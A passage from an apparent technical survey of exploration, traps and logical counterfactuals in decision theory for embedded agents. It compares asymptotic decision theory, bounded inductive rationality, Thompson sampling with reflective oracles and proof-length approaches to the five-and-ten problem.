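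A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that whether a choice counts as a trap depends on how the agent models its environment. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. An agent that treats this as one random environment takes A. If it instead treats it as a mixture of deterministic environments, in some of which A leads to hell, it faces a trap that no algorithm can guarantee avoiding. A is still the better choice, because the probabilities are the same in both cases. The commenter concludes that we can't expect an agent to deal successfully with every trap, but can aim for one that does best by our own beliefs.

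The same commenter explains that designers don't always use the maximising plan, even when they have a suitable prior, because computing it is usually intractable, whereas some exploring algorithms run efficiently. Exploration can then replace a calculation the agent can't perform, but it includes no check on whether an experiment is safe.

### Letting an adviser explore

If no algorithm can identify traps from nothing, someone has to supply the knowledge. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can act directly or delegate the round to an adviser, who may be human. It then sees which action the adviser took and what happened. The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the adviser:

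- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- In every state, the adviser takes an action that is best in the long run with at least some minimum probability.

The adviser may otherwise choose quite badly. Where there are no traps, even an adviser that chooses at random satisfies both conditions, so the agent can't succeed just by delegating every round.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each about both the environment and the adviser. From time to time it draws one of the hypotheses that still seem plausible and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser might take that action in the current state. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the adviser never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses as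 it makes observations, and discards any that become too improbable.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss, compared with the best policy for the true environment, approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient. If each round is discounted by a factor γ relative to the one before, the loss is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^¼, and the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^−¼. An agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead has a bound on its average loss that is ten times smaller, and makes about ten times as many delegations in total. The agent still has a small probability of delegating much more than this, or of discarding the true hypothesis and then making a fatal error. The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and requires the algorithm to be tuned to the discount factor in advance.

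Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by deferring to a mentor, and defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's behaviour. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with rewards and permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. The guarantee doesn't cover what Mentee does when it acts on its own, and Mentee could still enter a trap by generalising badly from what it has seen.

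Appel favours delegation early in an agent's life and thinks that evidence will later rule out most imaginary traps. The commenter who discussed heaven and hell is less confident. A prior over all programs contains simple hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then make predictions designed to mislead the agent. Earlier evidence can't rule them out, so the agent may face an irreversible choice without useful evidence. Delegation helps because the agent hands over the decision at that moment.

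Delegation is a more limited source of counterfactuals than random exploration. The agent gets evidence about actions the adviser is willing to take and learns to avoid the others, whether they are harmful or only unfamiliar. If the adviser wrongly avoids a good action, the agent may never discover what that action would have led to. Kosoy's proof also assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. A predictor that reads the agent's code would violate this assumption, just as it made random thefts poor evidence about the results of habitual theft.

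### Would an agent delete its exploration rule?

An agent that can edit its own program could resolve the conflict by removing the exploration rule. Appel expects any agent with an exploration step to do so "as it grew up", because of the potential for catastrophe. The argument is simple for AIXI, which always follows the plan with the highest expected utility according to its current beliefs. "AIXI with random exploration" is another plan, so by those beliefs its expected utility can't be higher. If AIXI expected an experiment to increase utility overall, it would already be doing it on purpose.

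A reader commenting on *Musings on Exploration* disagrees, arguing that an agent will keep its exploration rule if exploration is useful and the agent can recognise this. The reader's clearest case is the chicken rule. An agent that relies on it could see that without the rule it couldn't reason about the actions it doesn't take. The reader compares this to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because what the agent would do if it found a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds no such proof. The reader thinks the same considerations apply to exploration, but allows that the analogy may fail once theorists understand both better.

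Appel's argument is sound for AIXI, but AIXI doesn't have the problem that the exploration rule is meant to solve. AIXI is separate from its environment, so every action has a definite expected value, even one that AIXI is certain not to take. An embedded agent that relies on conditional expected utility can't assume, as AIXI can, that its estimates already include the full value of an experiment.

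The argument also relies on the agent's current beliefs to evaluate the rule. An agent with a dogmatic prior would be especially keen to delete its exploration rule because it is nearly certain that exploring leads to hell, even though the rule might be the only thing that could correct this belief. So even if an agent would remove the rule, it may not be better off without it.

The reply is stronger for the chicken rule than for exploration. A sound agent loses nothing by following the chicken rule but does lose utility by exploring, so whether to keep an exploration rule depends on the stakes. In the example with a $5 gap, deleting the rule saves 2.5 cents a round, but if the agent then settled permanently on the worse bill, it would lose $5 a round. An agent that counts all future rounds equally should therefore keep the rule if it thinks the chance of this is above 0.5%. If one of the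 actions were a trap, the same calculation could favour deletion. An agent that cares only about the present round would always delete the rule.

But an embedded agent has to estimate what will happen if it deletes the rule, which it may never have done before. A rich trader could mislead it about this action as easily as about the $10. Exploring the action at random wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would eventually delete the rule by chance, and nothing would then make it explore its way back.

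## Which exploring agents have proven guarantees?

The case for exploring is stronger if someone can prove that the agent will end up choosing well. Theorists have proved results of this kind for several agent designs, which differ in what leads the agent to try an action it rates poorly and in where it gets its estimates for actions it doesn't take.

### Acting on the most hopeful model

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016, is a method for agents built on logical inductors. It works without an exploration step by giving the agent a finite list of possible models of its problem, called embedders. An embedder is a program that takes any strategy, including one the agent never follows, and returns the payoff that strategy would get.

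In each round the agent does the following:

1. For each embedder, it uses its market's prices to find the strategy with the highest expected payoff.
2. It inserts its own program into each embedder and compares the expected result with the payoff it expects in reality. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance δ, it sets the embedder aside.
3. Among the remaining embedders, it picks the one that offers the highest payoff in step 1, and follows that embedder's best strategy.

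The tolerance shrinks towards zero over time. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, a forum post that criticises the method, explains that the optimism in step 3 eliminates models that are too optimistic, because the agent acts on these models and they then fail step 2.

Suppose the agent faces the $5 and the $10 with three embedders on its list:

- the true one returns $5 for the $5 bill and $10 for the $10 bill;
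- a gloomy one returns $5 for the $5 bill and nothing for the $10 bill;
- a rosy one returns $20 for the $5 bill and $10 for the $10 bill.

If the agent has always taken the $5, the gloomy embedder fits everything it has seen. But the true embedder also fits and gives a higher payoff, so the agent takes the $10. A rich trader can't prevent this by betting that the true embedder returns nothing for the $10. Other traders can run the embedder to see what it returns, so the bet is settled even if the agent never takes the $10.

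Once the agent takes the $10, the rosy embedder also fits, and it predicts a $20 payoff for taking the $5 bill. If the agent then takes the $5 with probability p, the embedder overstates the agent's average payoff by $15p, and step 2 excludes the embedder when this error exceeds δ. With δ at 15 cents, the agent can take the $5 on only about one day in a hundred, and less often as δ shrinks. Optimism therefore makes the agent explore, at an ever lower rate, but only by taking actions that look best according to some embedder on its list.

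The commenter on *Musings on Exploration* gave ADT as an example of larger agents learning from smaller ones. An embedder covers the whole series of agents, so when a small agent acts on the rosy embedder and gets only $5, this counts against the embedder for every larger agent. The millionth agent can therefore take the $10 at its only opportunity, provided that its problem resembles the earlier ones. It still has a small chance of being one of the agents that test an embedder.

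The method's main success is on Agent Simulates Predictor, Drescher's problem with a weak predictor, where the agent learned to take both boxes through random exploration. An ADT agent inserts whole strategies into the embedder, and even a weak predictor can foresee "always take one box". The true embedder returns $1,000,000 for that strategy and $1,000 for "always take both", so the ADT agent takes one box.

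### Two copies in a game of chicken

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that the agent will crash into a copy of itself in a game of chicken. Suppose that going straight while the other player swerves is worth 1, swerving is worth 0.8 and a crash is worth 0. In one embedder, player 2 learns to adapt to whatever strategy the agent inserts for player 1. If the agent inserts "always go straight", player 2 learns to swerve and the embedder returns 1. If the agent inserts its own program, it gets back the real game, so the embedder passes step 2. Both players then go straight, each expecting the other to swerve.

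Defenders of ADT reply that if an agent kept crashing, it would earn 0 while this embedder kept predicting 1, so the agent would reject the embedder. Their reply assumes that an embedder treats two programs the same way if they nearly always act the same way.

The game causes trouble even if they are right. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) uses it to refute a conjecture that ADT does as well as an agent that always follows the best strategy in the true embedder. Suppose the list contains two embedders:

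- "Copy" uses the inserted strategy for both players. Its best strategy is to swerve with probability 90%, which pays 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- "Delusion" uses the inserted strategy for player 1 only, and keeps the real ADT agent as player 2.

The agent settles into acting on "copy" in 90% of rounds and on "delusion" in the rest. Its opponent swerves in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds, so "delusion" assigns a value of 0.81 to going straight and 0.8 to swerving. The two embedders offer the same payoff, so the agent has no reason to change. But the players run the same program, so they act on "delusion" in the same rounds and crash. The agent earns 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 on average, when it could have earned 0.81.

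The remedy is a second filter. For each embedder that the agent might act on, the agent calculates the difference between the payoff for inserting the strategy that embedder recommends and the payoff for inserting the agent's own program in the cases where it chooses that strategy. It then multiplies this difference by the probability of that choice. In "delusion", inserting "go straight" returns 0.81, but the agent gets 0 whenever it actually goes straight, which happens with probability 0.1. The result is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so once the tolerance falls below this, the agent drops "delusion" and earns 0.81.

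Like Demski's Dutch book argument, this filter requires the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree. Both are weak when the agent almost never makes a particular choice, because the small probability hides any disagreement. The agent then relies on whatever the embedder returns.

With both filters and a finite list, the post proves that the agent's average payoff approaches what it would get by always following the true embedder's best strategy. The proof has four conditions:

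- the market's expectations for the real payoff are accurate on average in the long run;
- so are its expectations for the payoff of the true embedder's best strategy;
- the true embedder passes the original filter;
- the true embedder passes the added filter.

The last condition is the most demanding. "Delusion" is arguably the more realistic description of two separate players, but it fails. The theorem therefore applies only if the list includes another embedder, such as "copy", that fits the evidence equally well and makes the opponent's behaviour depend on the agent's choice. According to the post, the known toy problems have such an alternative.

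The method can fail completely if the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose a button always gives the agent a shock, and for every n there is an embedder in which the shocks stop after n presses and every later press gives a reward of 1. However many times the agent has pressed, some embedder still fits the evidence and predicts a reward of 1 for the next press, so the agent keeps pressing. A list that grows slowly might avoid this, but the post's proof doesn't carry over, because the tolerance would have to shrink as the list grew, and the true embedder might then fail the filters. ADT also optimises each choice separately, so it doesn't plan sequences of actions.

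### Hypotheses that keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not rely on a true model of the problem. Its agent faces a sequence of decision problems, picks one of finitely many options each time, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes, and does not assume there is a fact about what reward the other options would have given.

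The motivating example is the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice, and would then know that the option it rejected was better. No agent can both know this and choose the better option. But whenever an agent takes the second option, it gets 0, and it can learn this from experience.

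In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward, and it "outpromises" the agent when its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions.

**No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. After T rounds, the average excess is

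(1/T) · Σ (estimate − reward),

and its limit must be at most 0.

**Coverage.** If a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often, the agent must have tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. Over the tests, the hypothesis's record,

Σ (reward − promise),

must fall without limit.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 is never outpromised. To meet both, an agent must estimate at least as much as any reliable hypothesis promises and then earn as much as it estimated.

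### A run with two bills

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids the smaller of its promised reward and its current wealth. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommended option and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound over time, although the amount paid to all hypotheses per round approaches zero.

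Suppose the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Hypothesis 1 recommends the $5 and falsely promises 0.9, and hypothesis 2 recommends the $10 and promises 1. Their allowances in round n are 1/n and 1/(4n), and hypothesis 1 wins ties. The auction goes like this:

| Round | Bid for the $5 | Bid for the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | $5 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.61 | $5 |
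| 8 | 0.69 | 0.65 | $5 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.68 | $10 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.00 | $10 |

In each of rounds 2 to 7, hypothesis 1 pays 0.9 and gets back 0.5. Its allowance soon stops covering the loss, so its wealth falls below its promise and it can no longer bid 0.9. Hypothesis 2 wins in round 9, pays 0.68 and collects 1. After that, it can always afford to bid 1, and the agent always takes the $10.

Unlike the rich trader with its void bets, a hypothesis in this auction cannot bet against an option. To keep the agent from taking the $10, it must repeatedly win the auction for the $5, and each win costs it money. Unfounded pessimism about an untried action therefore has no lasting effect.

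The agent can still be led to test hypotheses that promise too much. This doesn't happen in the example, because the $10 has the highest possible reward and no hypothesis can promise more. But if the $5 were worth only 0.4 and the $10 were worth 0.8, a hypothesis that falsely promises 1 for the $5 would win another test each time its allowance had built up enough, and this would go on forever. With an allowance of 1/n in round n, it receives about 14.4 in the first million rounds. Apart from the first few rounds, each test uses up at least 0.4, so it can win only a few dozen. The agent therefore explores less and less often, without needing a coin or a schedule. However, if one of the options with an inflated promise were a trap, the agent would eventually take it.

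The agent also has to be slightly harder to compute than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could promise 1 for a different option every time the agent estimated less than 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis and so would fail the coverage condition. In this theory, the definition of rationality implies that its hypotheses cannot predict the agent, whereas epsilon-chicken imposes this as a separate rule.

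### What the two conditions guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent will average a reward of at least L in the long run if some option yields at least L whenever the agent takes it, and a hypothesis can identify that option and compute L efficiently. This is because such a hypothesis can always recommend the option and predict a reward of L. The option always yields at least that much, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimates are then almost always at least L, and since it can't overestimate, its average reward must be at least L too. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent therefore learns to take the certain 1/2 on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

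The same theorem makes the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is accurate, because taking one box then always pays $1,000,000. But in Agent Simulates Predictor, it makes the agent take both boxes. A hypothesis that can compute the predictor's forecast can recommend both boxes and promise exactly the amount they contain, so its promise is always correct. The agent must then earn that much on average, which it can do only by taking both boxes. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent earns less than ADT does.

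The comparison reverses when a perfect predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the agent doesn't take. One box is plain, and the other is shiny and itself worth $10. An agent that tests promises finds the plain box empty every time it takes it, so it takes the shiny one and earns $10. An ADT agent without the second filter may treat the boxes' contents as independent of its choice. The box it takes less often then looks more valuable, so it switches between them, taking the shiny box about 50.5% of the time and earning about $5 a round.

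Another theorem shows that if an option is a lottery with an efficiently computable average payoff μ, the agent earns at least μ on average. The payoffs don't have to be truly random, as long as the agent can't pick out in advance a set of rounds in which they average something else. Suppose one option in round t pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount x. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the agent learns to choose the digit when x is below 1/2 and x when it is above. The digit pays 0.5 on average, so a hypothesis that promises 0.49 for it exceeds its promises by a total of about 10 over 1,000 tests, and the agent can't go on rejecting it.

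These results depend on comparing the reward from following each hypothesis with the reward it promised, rather than with the rewards from other hypotheses. Suppose an agent chooses from a different set of numbers each round and receives the number it picks as its reward. If it tests the policy "take the largest" mainly in rounds where every number is small, that policy may average less than a worse one tested in better rounds. Comparing rewards with promises removes this bias, because a sensible hypothesis promises less in a poor round. Testing policies at random would also remove it, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on the agent having a source of randomness that its environment can't predict.

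They also reject regret as a standard. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best option would have paid, so it depends on the rewards of options the agent didn't take. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p. One box pays 1/4 + p/2, and two boxes pay p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes both earns 0.25 and has no regret. Minimising regret would therefore make the agent earn less, because it would lower regret by reducing what two boxes pay.

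### When two such agents meet

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that when two of these agents play the same game repeatedly, each earns in the long run at least its maximin payoff, which is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed choice, whatever the other does. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are agents meeting the two conditions whose play comes as close to that pattern as one likes.

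In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this allows lasting cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6, mutual defection pays each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. The maximin payoff is 0.2. The proof constructs two agents that always estimate 0.5, cooperate in, say, 95% of rounds, and use the rest for tests. When one player tests the hypothesis "defect and get 1", the other defects too, so the test yields 0.2 and the hypothesis's record falls by 0.8. No hypothesis that predicts more than 0.5 ever does well in a test, so both agents meet the coverage condition.

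These agents get good results from misleading tests. An agent that defected in an ordinary round would get 1, but it defects only when its partner is punishing it, so defection looks worse than it normally would be. The security guard's random thefts misled in the opposite direction because they went unpunished. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the two conditions, but the proof relies on the players coordinating their test rounds, so it doesn't show that two agents built separately would cooperate.

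Theorems of this type, called folk theorems, usually concern players who cooperate now to protect their earnings in later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues consider their theorem unrelated to those because their agents try to maximise only the current reward. The agents also ignore any effect of a choice on later problems. All the guarantees concern the long run.

### Drawing one hypothesis at random

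A Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it. The method also suits agents that plan ahead, which follow the best policy for the drawn hypothesis for some time, then update their probabilities and draw again. Suppose an agent gives 99% to the hypothesis that the $10 is worthless and 1% to the truth. An expected utility maximiser that cares only about today values the $10 at ten cents, so it takes the $5. A Thompson sampler takes the $10 when it draws the true hypothesis, after 100 draws on average, and that one trial is enough to correct its belief.

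This also lets the agent escape a dogmatic prior, because it will sometimes act on the hypothesis that hell does not exist. If hell does exist, acting on that hypothesis destroys the agent's prospects.

Thompson sampling can only work if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. This is hard to ensure when the environment contains other learning agents. Each agent's hypotheses need to include the strategies of the others, who choose their best strategies based on hypotheses about the first agent, and so on without end. Finding beliefs that give every agent's best strategy a positive probability is called the grain of truth problem. A list of all computable strategies isn't enough, because the best strategy for an agent with such a list is generally not computable and so isn't on the list.

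Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. An example is whether a program returns 1 with probability above 1/2. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself in this way, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the borderline case in which either answer is allowed.

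With this oracle, the agent's hypotheses can include every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. The best strategy for such an agent is also computable with the oracle, so the agent already considers possible an environment that contains another player using that strategy.

Even so, agents that maximise expected utility in an unknown environment may stop exploring too soon and play badly. Thompson samplers, however, converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0, meaning that no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The proof combines the grain of truth with an earlier result that a Thompson sampler's expected payoff approaches the best still attainable in any environment on its list.

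This guarantee doesn't ensure a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two Thompson samplers may not learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and chance. As with asymptotic optimality in general, the guarantee also doesn't cover payoffs the agent has already lost in a trap.

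Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extend the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They find strategies with a grain of truth for every computable game, including games in which players take turns. Some of these strategies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know the rules of the game. The strategies are limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that eventually stops changing. This brings them closer to something a real computer could run, but they still aren't practical because there is generally no way to tell when the guesses have stopped changing.

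Each hypothesis in this setting specifies what follows every action the agent might take, so the agent always has a counterfactual to use. Thompson sampling makes it try actions that are best under some hypothesis it still considers possible. But its hypotheses don't predict its own choice. If a predictor in the environment runs a copy of the agent, the agent treats the copy's behaviour as part of the environment, unaffected by its own action. The theorems allow for other players who model the agent, but the agent doesn't reason about what its own choice implies about those players.

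### Agents that predict their own actions

Two papers from 2025 give the agent hypotheses about its own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter do this with a variant of AIXI called "joint AIXI". Ordinary AIXI predicts only its observations and rewards, and takes its actions as given. Joint AIXI treats actions and observations as one sequence that a single set of rules might explain. Its prior covers all the probability distributions for that sequence that a program can approximate from below. It evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as in evidential decision theory.

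This prior gives every finite sequence of actions and observations a positive probability, so the agent's conditional expectations are never 0/0. But they can still be unreasonable, as in the examples of the cosmic rays and the rich trader. An agent with a universal prior is guaranteed to learn a sequence only if the process that generates it is among the prior's hypotheses. Joint AIXI generates part of its own sequence by calculating which action has the highest expected value, and that calculation is too hard for any of its hypotheses.

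Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about the agent's actions, so they treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them and show that the agent then fails to learn some sequences. They offer joint AIXI to make the failures of this approach precise, not as a solution. Given their results, we can't assume the agent's predictions are accurate even for actions it takes, and its predictions for actions it never takes have still less support.

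*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to fix this. It attributes joint AIXI's trouble to the same gap, that the agent is probably outside the class of models it uses to predict itself. The paper combines reflective oracles with a "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor designed for agents that are part of what they predict, to get a new class of models and a mixture over them. These solve the grain of truth problem for an agent that predicts its own actions. The paper then uses the mixture to define what it calls a universally intelligent embedded agent.

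A grain of truth ensures that the agent can learn to predict what happens, including its own actions. This is an advance over joint AIXI, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two bills. If the agent always takes the $5, all its observations concern the $5. A hypothesis on which the $10 is worthless predicts those observations as well as the truth does, so their relative weights never change. Leike and Hutter found the same limit in ordinary AIXI. An agent that predicts itself well may even be worse off, because it becomes nearly certain that it won't take the $10. It still needs a reason to try the $10, or some other way to estimate its value.

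| Agent | Why it tries actions it might otherwise reject | Estimates for actions it doesn't take | What theorists have proved | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic decision theory | It acts on the most hopeful embedder that fits the evidence | The embedder supplies them, and the filters barely check those for very rare choices | Its average payoff approaches that of the true embedder's best strategy | Finite list of embedders, one choice at a time, and the true embedder must pass both filters |
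| Bounded inductive rationality | It tests any hypothesis that keeps promising more than its own estimate | None: the theory defines no rewards for them | It earns at least any efficiently computable guaranteed payoff or lottery average; two agents can sustain cooperation | Long run only, ignores effects on later rounds, and takes both boxes against a predictor its hypotheses can simulate |
| Thompson sampling with reflective oracles | It acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs | Every hypothesis supplies them | Players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, even in unknown games | Needs an idealised oracle or limit-computable strategies, may settle on mutual defection, and gives no protection from traps |
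| Self-predicting universal agents | Predicting its own actions gives it no reason to | Conditional predictions, which its observations may never test | Joint AIXI fails to learn some sequences; a reflective inductor restores the grain of truth | A grain of truth alone doesn't make estimates for untaken actions accurate |

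## Can an agent evaluate an action without ever taking it?

An agent that never takes the $10 bill has no record of what happens when it does, so it has to estimate the outcome another way. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* uses a coin toss to show why observations alone can't supply that estimate. You guess heads and the coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the natural answer is that the coin would still have landed tails, which holds the coin fixed. But one could instead hold fixed the fact that the guess and the coin differed, and then the coin would have landed heads. Both answers fit everything that happened. We reject the second because we have a causal model in which guesses don't affect coins. An agent reasoning about its own program also needs some basis for choosing between counterfactuals.

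### Exploring early

The most modest proposal keeps exploration but makes the decision to explore sooner. Nisan Stiennon's *An environment for studying counterfactuals* discusses early exploration, in which an early stage of the logical inductor decides when to explore, for instance by applying the epsilon-chicken rule to its own prices. A predictor that runs for longer than this early stage can compute the same prices and foresee the exploration. This helps in Agent Simulates Predictor, where ordinary exploration misleads the agent because the predictor can't predict when it happens.

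Stiennon objects that the later stages of the inductor can predict the exploration too. Suppose the early stage makes the agent take the $10 on 1% of days, and the agent otherwise takes the $5. By the time the later market values the two bills, it has run long enough to determine what the early stage decided. On the other 99% of days, it can rule out the agent taking the $10, so the conditional expectation for the $10 is again a ratio of two vanishing prices. The agent could rely on the early estimates instead, but it would then ignore everything the market has learned since.

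### Grading an agent on its counterfactuals

Stiennon turned this difficulty into a family of decision problems. The agent doesn't choose an action directly. It outputs a probability distribution for each action, describing what would happen if that action occurred. The environment calculates expected utilities from these distributions and usually carries out the action that comes out best, but with a small probability it carries out an exploratory action. The agent has two inputs:

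- a prior that accurately describes the whole problem, including the agent's own behaviour;
- an observation that may reveal anything about the world, including whether the environment is about to explore.

The prior has to describe the agent's behaviour, which depends on the prior. Stiennon therefore defines the two together as a fixed point, much as a reflective oracle's answers have to be consistent with the programs that consult it. An agent does well if, at every such fixed point, it gets high utility and its distribution for the action that occurs is accurate. The distributions for the other actions aren't assessed, since there is nothing to compare them with.

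An agent can do fairly well by ignoring the observation and conditioning the prior on each action, since exploration gives every action a positive probability. But suppose the $10 bill is counterfeit, and worthless, on a third of days, and the observation reveals which days these are. The agent that ignores the observation values the $10 at ⅔ × $10 = $6.67 and takes it every day, apart from exploration. An agent that used the observation would take the $5 on the counterfeit days and average

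⅔ × $10 + ⅓ × $5 = $8.33.

To get this higher average, the agent might update its prior on the observation. But it would then also learn that the environment won't explore today. If it always takes the $5 on genuine days, taking the $10 now has probability zero, and the prior no longer determines what would happen if it did.

In this example, the agent could update on the news about the bill and ignore the news about exploration. It is harder to see how a logical inductor could do this, because the computation that improves its estimates of payoffs may also reveal what the agent will do. Stiennon models this growth in knowledge as an update on the observation. He planned to define an agent that is optimal for every problem in the family, and hoped a general solution would also work for logical induction.

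One commenter objected that exploration is a hack. An agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, because it might still find a good argument for any option, and the commenter thought this uncertainty should be enough to give every option a positive probability. Another reader asked why, in that case, almost every algorithm for choosing repeatedly among uncertain options explores. The reply was that early trials in such problems inform later choices, whereas exploring in a one-off problem only makes the counterfactuals well defined. Stiennon agreed that exploration is a hack, but thought that where the positive probabilities come from is a separate question from what the counterfactuals should be.

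### Training a market for each action

A logical inductor has a single set of prices, so an agent gets its conditional expectations by dividing one price by another. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, avoids the division by giving the market a separate set of prices for each action. (A Garrabrant inductor is a logical inductor.) On each day:

1. Every trader receives a possible action as an extra input and chooses its trades on the supposition that the agent takes that action.
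2. The market uses these trades to set prices for that action, and repeats the process for every other action.
3. The agent calculates the expected utility of each action from that action's prices, and takes the best one.
4. The market judges the traders by the trades they made for the action the agent took.

The traders therefore learn to predict well when their input is the action the agent actually takes. The hope is that this skill carries over to the other actions. If a trader has become rich by predicting that each bill is worth its face value, its prediction for the $10 bill will be right even if the agent has only ever taken the $5 bill.

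But another trader might predict $5 for the $5 bill and nothing for the $10 bill. It does just as well as the first trader as long as the agent takes the $5. If it starts with most of the money, the agent keeps taking the $5, and the market never tests the one prediction on which the two traders disagree. This is the same problem as the rich trader's void bet, except that this scheme involves no division. A trader that can predict the agent's choice also has no incentive to be accurate about the $10, because that prediction won't count. Benson-Tilsen says that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a natural baseline. Exploration would make the market test the predictions about the $10, but then the scheme would no longer be a substitute for exploration.

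### Trusting the shorter proof

Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length suggests a way for an agent to evaluate taking the $10 without ever having taken it. In the plain five-and-ten problem, the genuine proof of the $10's payoff is short. A spurious proof must first show that the agent won't take the $10, which may require tracing the agent's long search. An agent that trusts the shorter proof judges the $10 by what it can prove before proving that it won't take the $10. The conjecture came out of a MIRI workshop in May 2015, where participants nicknamed it the "trolljecture" after many failed attempts to refute it.

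*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* turns the comparison into a number. Take some axioms, including the supposition that the agent takes the action, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from them. The value of φ, which plays the part of a probability, is

v(φ) = d(not φ) / (d(φ) + d(not φ)).

Suppose the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is 100 symbols long, and the shortest proof of the opposite is 9,900. The value of "taking the $10 yields $10" is then 9,900 / 10,000 = 0.99. If the universe ran a long computation before paying, and the genuine proof also took 9,900 symbols, the value would be 0.5 and the method would give no guidance.

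The values also stay away from 0 and 1 if the axioms lead quickly to a contradiction, because everything then has a fairly short proof. The post suggests that this may be a good feature. A mathematician can reason fairly confidently about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's real proof is very long. But this also means that an embedded agent's counterfactuals get worse as the agent gets better at predicting itself.

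The more serious problem is that the shorter proof can be the wrong one. In Eisenstat's universe, where the better action would yield 10 because PA is consistent, PA proves that the action yields 0. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* adds a version in which the agent looks for a proof of length at most n that the action yields 10. The proof that the action yields 0 is then short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n.

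PA can also prove that the action yields 10, because simulating the agent shows that it takes the other action, and any claim about what this one would yield then follows. That proof must be longer than n, since the agent would have taken the better action if it had found such a proof within its limit. So the short proof gives the wrong counterfactual, and the right one has only a long proof, which is also spurious. As with the troll under the bridge, the problem arises because PA can reason backward from the action to its cause in a short proof.

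*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the method by adding "PA is consistent" to the axioms. With this axiom and the supposition that the agent takes the better action, a payoff of 10 follows almost immediately from the text of the universe. A proof of any other payoff has to go through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it is longer. This handles Eisenstat's example, but an update to the post reports that he also found a counterexample to the revised conjecture. The conjecture also covered only "third person" counterfactuals, which an observer might use to describe the agent. The post makes no claim about what an agent would do if it chose its own actions this way.

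### Making impossible bets pay out

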